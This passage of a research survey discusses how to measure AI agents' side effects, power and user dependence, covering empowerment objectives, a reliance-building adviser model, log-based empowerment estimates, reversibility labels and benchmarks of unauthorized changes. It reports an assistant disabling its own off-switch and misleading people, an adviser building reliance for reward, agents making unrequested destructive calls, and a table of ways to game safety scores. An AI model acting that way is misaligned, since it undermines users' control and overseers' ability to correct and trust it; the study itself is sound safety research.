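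Some of the predicted behaviour is worrying. The assistant might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the assistant for letting people's beliefs differ from its own predictions. The assistant would also usually disable a button that destroys it, but would leave a pause button working unless people depended on the assistant too much. This is because the objective has no baseline. It compares the futures that the assistant's actions lead to, and in those futures destroying the assistant takes power from everyone it helps. The more people depend on the assistant, the more power they would lose, even if the assistant created the dependence.

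In a 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version of the objective in a gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment had only one person, so it couldn't test how a robot with this objective would share power between people.

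### Advice that becomes a habit

An assistant can also reduce someone's control without moving a box, by becoming the one who decides. Oberman models this with a number ε, the fraction of the time that a person follows an AI's advice. The next state of the world comes from a mixture:

(1 − ε) × (what the person would do alone) + ε × (what the message directs)

Each message can also change the person's reliance on the AI:

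next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η (eta) is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. If η is 0.1 for every message and reliance doesn't fade, it rises from 0 to 10%, 19% and 27% over the first three messages, and reaches 65% after ten. If δ is 0.05, reliance levels off at two thirds.

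The index of loss compares the person at the start, with no adviser, to the same person later on:

loss = value attainable alone at the start − expected value from now on

Both values use the utility function the person had at the start. Oberman splits the loss into the damage already done to the person's situation and the value they can no longer guarantee regardless of what the adviser says, then subtracts a credit if the adviser is helping.

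Suppose that in every round a person can do a hard task worth 1 or an easy one worth 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task, for a total of 20 when γ is 0.95. The adviser recommends the easy one. Once reliance reaches 30%, the person can guarantee only 0.7 per round, or 14 in total, so the loss is 6. If the adviser instead always recommends the hard task, the person still gets 20, and the credit of 6 brings the index to 0. But an overseer who saw only the index would miss that the person can still guarantee only 14, because they couldn't resist if the advice turned bad.

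Limiting how much a person relies on an agent bounds the guarantee they lose, but not the damage to their situation. Suppose a person follows advice only 5% of the time, and the adviser always directs them towards a bad state that nobody can leave. After 50 rounds, they have about an 8% chance of having avoided it.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Comparing each message's effect with the person's current reliance cannot catch a manipulative adviser. In this check, a message passes if the distributions of the person's next action and its result, with and without the message, differ in total variation distance by no more than current reliance. Oberman proves that every message passes, because current reliance is the most that any one message can shift the distribution.

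A stricter, fixed limit wouldn't solve the problem either. A flattering message can recommend what the person was already going to do, which changes nothing at the next step but still increases their reliance. The stepwise baseline has this weakness because each comparison starts with the person as they are now, including their existing reliance. Inaction rollouts wouldn't help in this model, because an adviser that falls silent has no further effect, however much the person depends on it.

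The length of a conversation can determine whether an adviser has a reason to build reliance. Oberman assumes that the adviser's reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on the adviser more approve of it more. In the example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now, because it is slightly less useful. It raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round until the session ends and reliance resets to zero. With γ = 0.95, sending such a message in the first of fifteen rounds adds a discounted total of 0.097 to later approval, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a session of sixteen rounds it adds 0.102, so the adviser's best policy changes from always answering helpfully to building reliance first.

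The loss at sixteen rounds is tiny, because only one such message recovers the reward it gives up and reliance reaches 1%. Without resets, the same adviser would build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person followed its advice 47% of the time and their guarantee had fallen from 20 to about 10.5. The reward is the same in every case, so testing the adviser in short sessions could miss the problem. The threshold depends on numbers chosen for illustration, and a real assistant's could be very different.

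### What the measures assume about people

In a chaotic world, counterfactual harm can be nearly the same for every action. Suppose each of a million people has a 1% chance of an accident next year, and toggling a lamp disturbs the air enough to change who has one. Each person then has a 0.99 × 0.01 chance of an accident that they would otherwise have avoided. The expected number of people harmed is 9,900, and almost any other action would give the same result. An equal number are expected to benefit, but the formula counts harm separately, so the benefits don't offset it. The harm drops to 0 if the causal model treats accidents as background noise that is identical in both worlds, so the score depends on how much detail the model includes. The measures based on empowerment, attainable goals and reliance avoid this problem by averaging over chance events.

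Those measures can still give different results for the same situation. Suppose the agent that locked the person out of the room opens the door whenever they ask. Heitzig and Potham calculate what people can attain given what the agent will actually do, so the person keeps nearly all their power. Under Oberman's worst-case guarantee, the person can no longer be sure of ever switching on the lamp. The guarantee is better at detecting dependence, while Heitzig and Potham's measure better describes daily life with an agent that behaves well.

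Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of human behaviour, so an assistant could wrongly conclude that it was empowering people. Oberman assumes that people either follow a message or do what they had already planned. This leaves out a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Such a person can guarantee at least as much as the model predicts, so the model's upper limits on their loss are too pessimistic. But the model also treats people's unaided skill as fixed, although it may fade with disuse.

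The measures also require different knowledge of the person's goals. Counterfactual harm requires the person's actual utility function, while Oberman's index requires the one they had before they met the adviser. The adviser may change what the person wants over a long relationship, a problem Oberman leaves to future work. Someone who has come to prefer the easy task would have a large loss by their old standards, though they might honestly report no loss.

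## Can these measures be applied to today's AI agents?

Almost all the results so far come from worlds that researchers could describe completely or simulate exactly. Nobody can do either for the file systems, browsers and company accounts in which language models work. But a model's overseers have logs of what it did, and they can test what each software tool changes and write down which changes a task permits. Researchers have used these logs, tests and lists of permitted changes to build rough versions of the theoretical measures.

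### Empowerment from logs

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) estimates how much an agent's actions reveal about what happens next, using only logs of its observations and actions. The measure, called effective empowerment, is the mutual information between an action and the state a random number of steps later, given the state in which the agent acted.

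The EELMA method first uses a language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two wordings of the same fact get similar lists. It then trains two scoring functions to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch that includes observations from other runs. One function uses only the current observation, and the other also uses the action. The average difference between their scores estimates how many bits of information the action adds about the later observation.

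Song and colleagues checked EELMA in two text games where they could calculate the right answer, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they varied the wording of the observations, simply counting states worked badly because each wording counted as a new state. In the grid, the typical error from counting was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

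They then applied it to four models, including GPT-4o and o3, in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, models with higher scores earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site, scores and reward were not related, perhaps because the tasks depended on reasoning about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, although simpler measures, such as how many different states an agent visited, did worse.

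Some high scores had little to do with skill. One model did poorly on the simulated Reddit but scored well because it went to real websites in 40% of its runs. That high score is a flaw in a measure of ability, but an overseer would want to know about the visits. The problem of the bystander's notes recurred in a customer-service test where every model nearly always failed. The smaller models scored highest because they invented invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message.

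To test whether the score identifies important steps, Song and colleagues changed one site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09, although the estimator was given no information that logging in mattered. The true score of a step can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid steps were too low by at least 0.09 bits on average, a third of the score for valid ones. The test compared valid logins only with failed ones, not with ordinary clicks, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise.

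A step's score also depends on how unusual it is. Suppose a valid password always opens the administrator's panel and nothing else does. If the agent enters a valid password half the time, that step scores 1 bit. If it does so 99% of the time, the step scores about 0.01 bits, although the panel gives the agent just as much power.

This happens because EELMA drops the maximum from the definition of empowerment. An agent that knows the password but never uses it gets no credit for the access it could have. As with causal strength, an agent that smashes the vase every time scores 0.

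The method also can't fully separate influence from prediction, since nobody sets the agent's actions from outside. Suppose half the logged tasks ask for the lamp to be on and half for it to be off, and the agent starts by announcing which state was requested. The announcement predicts the lamp's later state, so its measured influence can be as high as 1 bit even if it affects nothing.

EELMA is at least practical. In WebArena, it added about 5% overhead to collecting the runs. A sudden high score may be worth investigating, but a low score is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

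### Can the agent undo it?

An alternative is to label each tool by how easily someone could reverse what it does. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes of reversibility and applies them to 536 tools that AI agents can call.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading from a database | 62% |
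| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly | Saving a version of some files in Git | 6% |
| R2 | A further action with an acceptable result at a known cost | Creating a database table | 3% |
| R3 | Help from a person or outside process, or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes lined up for Git to save | 7% |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Running any command that changes a database | 21% |

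R1 requires that a record of the earlier state exists, that whoever the agent works for has the authority to restore it, and that no outsider has seen the change. Deleting a public message therefore doesn't make posting it reversible, because outsiders may already have read it.

A class roughly indicates whether the state just before the call can still be reached, so the scale is a five-point version of unreachability with a stepwise baseline. It improves on the original by including who has the authority to restore things and what other people have learned. But it leaves out the comparison across all other states that relative reachability added, so the score stops growing at R4. For example, sending a stranger one customer's address gets the same class as sending the whole customer database.

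Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some of the promised undo methods work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterwards, and the researchers restored the saved copy. This recovered the original file exactly but erased the other person's work in every trial. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they overlapped. Deleting a table that the agent had created likewise returned a database to its starting state, but also lost a row that someone had since added. Returning to the starting state can therefore be a form of interference, as in the sushi world.

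The labels are uncertain. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels. Most of the ratings that differed were stricter than the originals.

The researchers replayed 2,158 recorded runs and noted where a system using the classes would have asked for permission. In 29 runs, they could identify the action by which an attacker's planted instructions succeeded. The system would have asked before all 29 of these actions, while a simple rule of asking before every write would have caught 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. Without that assumption, the system would also have caught 18, and it would have interrupted harmless runs about as often as the simple rule (1,891 times against 1,895).

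*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1. For each tool that changes something, a person records which other tool reverses it and how completely. If the agent tries to make a booking, for example, the program looks for a way to cancel it and lowers the score for any cancellation fee. An action that no tool can reverse scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, and the program blocks anything below 0.80.

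Taking the lowest score has the same weakness as unreachability. If one booking with a small fee scores 0.9, ten such bookings also score 0.9, though they cost ten times as much to undo.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Blocking hard-to-reverse actions raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18, but the two strongest did worse. One of those two fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the shop tasks. Kang and colleagues point out that task reward doesn't measure how much harm the blocking prevented. The results do show that treating irreversible actions as unwanted can lower task reward, since customers often ask for things that nobody can undo.

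### Changes that nobody asked for

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures unwanted changes directly. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each comes with a list of the writes that the user has authorized, where a write is any action that changes a record. After each run, a program subtracts that list, along with a few bookkeeping changes:

unauthorized changes = writes the agent made − writes the user authorized

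Suppose a user asks an agent to write a reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent also comments on the company's internal ticket about the outage, the comment counts. If the request is ambiguous, the list is empty, because the agent should ask before doing anything.

Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests were the main problem. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs had unauthorized changes. Models that finished a similar share of tasks could make unauthorized changes at very different rates, from 5.5% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

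This score measures the difference the agent made. Only the agent changes the records, so its writes account for the difference between the outcome and a world in which it did nothing. The list then exempts the effects that the user wanted, much as Armstrong and Levinstein exempted an AI's useful output. Butterfly effects hardly arise, because the description covers only the software's own records. But the description also omits whatever happens after an email arrives, and the score doesn't measure how serious a change is, apart from recording whether outsiders can see it.

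A score of zero has a clear meaning only if people agree on what the user authorized. Three people checked a sample of changes and mostly agreed. Where a clear majority emerged, it matched the benchmark's label on 72 of 78 changes. An agent that asks about everything would also score zero, so the benchmark tracks unnecessary questions separately. Telling three models to seek confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52–71%, but it also lowered the rate at which they achieved the user's goal by 13–17 percentage points.

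*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses a worked solution to each task as the baseline. The paper rescores logs from a popular test of tool use that checks only the state after each request. That test can't detect offsetting such as deleting a file and then recreating it, so an agent that does this gets full marks.

The researchers ran the test's 128 functions from many starting points and compared the state before and after to learn what each function does. They found that 49 changed the state. Two people and two language models then judged which of those were destructive, meaning they delete data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. Any destructive call beyond those in the worked solution counts against the agent.

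On the basic tasks, the score of the official leader, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, fell from 77% to 62.5% when unrequested destructive calls and repeated writes were counted as failures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69%, which put it ahead. Models were especially likely to make unrequested destructive calls when the function they needed was missing and they used another one instead.

The totals depend heavily on the judges. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls according to one judge's list and 201 according to the final list, which included every function that any judge had marked. The ranking of models barely changed between lists, so the count is better for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

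### Options lost by looking

In both benchmarks, reading a record can't remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests agents in 60 small worlds where it can. In one of them, a dance can go ahead only if a dragon head was loaded onto a van, and people forget to load it 70% of the time. The agent can travel back in time once and load it, but it can't change anything it has already seen in a record. If it has seen a photo of the head left behind, it can no longer load the head. Looking at the photo first therefore cuts the best possible chance of success from 100% to 30%.

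A program calculates the best achievable chance of success before and after each step, and the agent's loss is the difference. This is a loss of attainable utility, with the agent's own task as the only reward. DeepSeek Flash read the harmful record in 4% of episodes, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56%. Attaching a one-line reminder to every record reduced the rate to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet.

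The loss has a clear zero and a sensible scale, and it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about which actions are destructive. But it is exact only because the worlds are tiny. Nobody could calculate the best achievable outcome for an agent with access to a company's accounts. The loss also leaves out options that matter only to other people.

### Training on the scores

Most of these scores are used for reporting, but developers could also train agents to improve them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) came close to this in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, where they trained small models on logs that had passed an automatic check. A log passed if the agent got confirmation before doing anything destructive, didn't repeat writes such as payments, and read a record before changing it. Before training, one model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends on the test tasks.

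The trained models learned to ask before using familiar tools, but did so much less often with new ones, apparently because they had linked the habit to the tools' names. On the services used in *CAREFUL-Bench*, the training made one kind of side effect worse, increasing the number of unneeded writes two- to fourfold.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* reuses the attainable-utility penalty with evaluators' scores in place of learned values.

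The table shows how an agent under pressure to improve each score could do so without becoming safer.

| Score | A way to improve it without becoming safer |
|---|---|
| Effective empowerment, if the aim is to lower it | Do the same harmful thing every time |
| Reversibility | Cause harm that someone can undo, such as a short power cut |
| Unauthorized writes | Ask about everything and finish nothing |
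| Unrequested destructive calls | Do the damage with functions that nobody marked as destructive |
| Loss of achievable success | Remove options that only other people need |

### Do users still get what they want?

All of these methods follow what the agent does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check on users, which needs only two averages from logs of their sessions. P is the share of sessions in which users got what they wanted. K is the average number of goals that a session satisfied, wanted or not, out of a list of N possible goals. If all the goals are equally likely, Q = K/N is the chance that a session would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. These averages set a floor on goal revelation, or what an observer could learn about a user's goal:

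goal revelation ≥ P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

Suppose there are ten possible goals, users get what they want in 80% of sessions, and the average session satisfies two of the ten goals. Then Q is 0.2, and goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits out of a possible 3.3. If users succeeded in only 20% of sessions, they would do no better than chance and the bound would be 0.

Goal revelation can be high even when users fail, as in the swapped-wires example. If users *never* got what they wanted and each session satisfied two other goals, the bound would be 0.32 bits, because an observer could rule out those two goals. An overseer therefore has to check that P is greater than Q before treating a positive bound as a good sign.

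The two averages are easy to estimate from a modest number of sessions, but someone has to label what each user wanted and which goals each session satisfied. The bound also uses chance as its baseline, not the same people working without the AI, so it can't show whether an assistant has reduced what they can get. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the bound as a measurement rather than something to train on.

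### What developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI both discuss destructive or unauthorized actions when they release new models, often comparing them with earlier ones. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", and its analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on a measure of "self-initiated risky behavior". Anthropic also assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is an overall judgement and not a measurement of influence. It raised this assessment from "very low" to "low" with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

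OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's summary, reports that the model triggered about half as many high-severity misalignment warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was also more likely to stay within the scope it was given.

These comparisons use an older model as the baseline. They show whether models are improving, but they don't give the score a meaningful zero, since half as many warnings could still be far too many. The result also depends on what the developer counts as a serious warning.

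OpenAI's monitoring of Astra in use comes closer to a counterfactual measure. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the monitor checks for signs that an agent is exceeding its instructions, such as destructive changes that nobody requested, and can pause or stop the agent. The implied baseline is what the user asked for, as in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, but here nobody has listed the permitted changes in advance. Such a monitor checks for misbehaviour rather than control, so it might not flag a model that holds an administrator's password and never misuses it.
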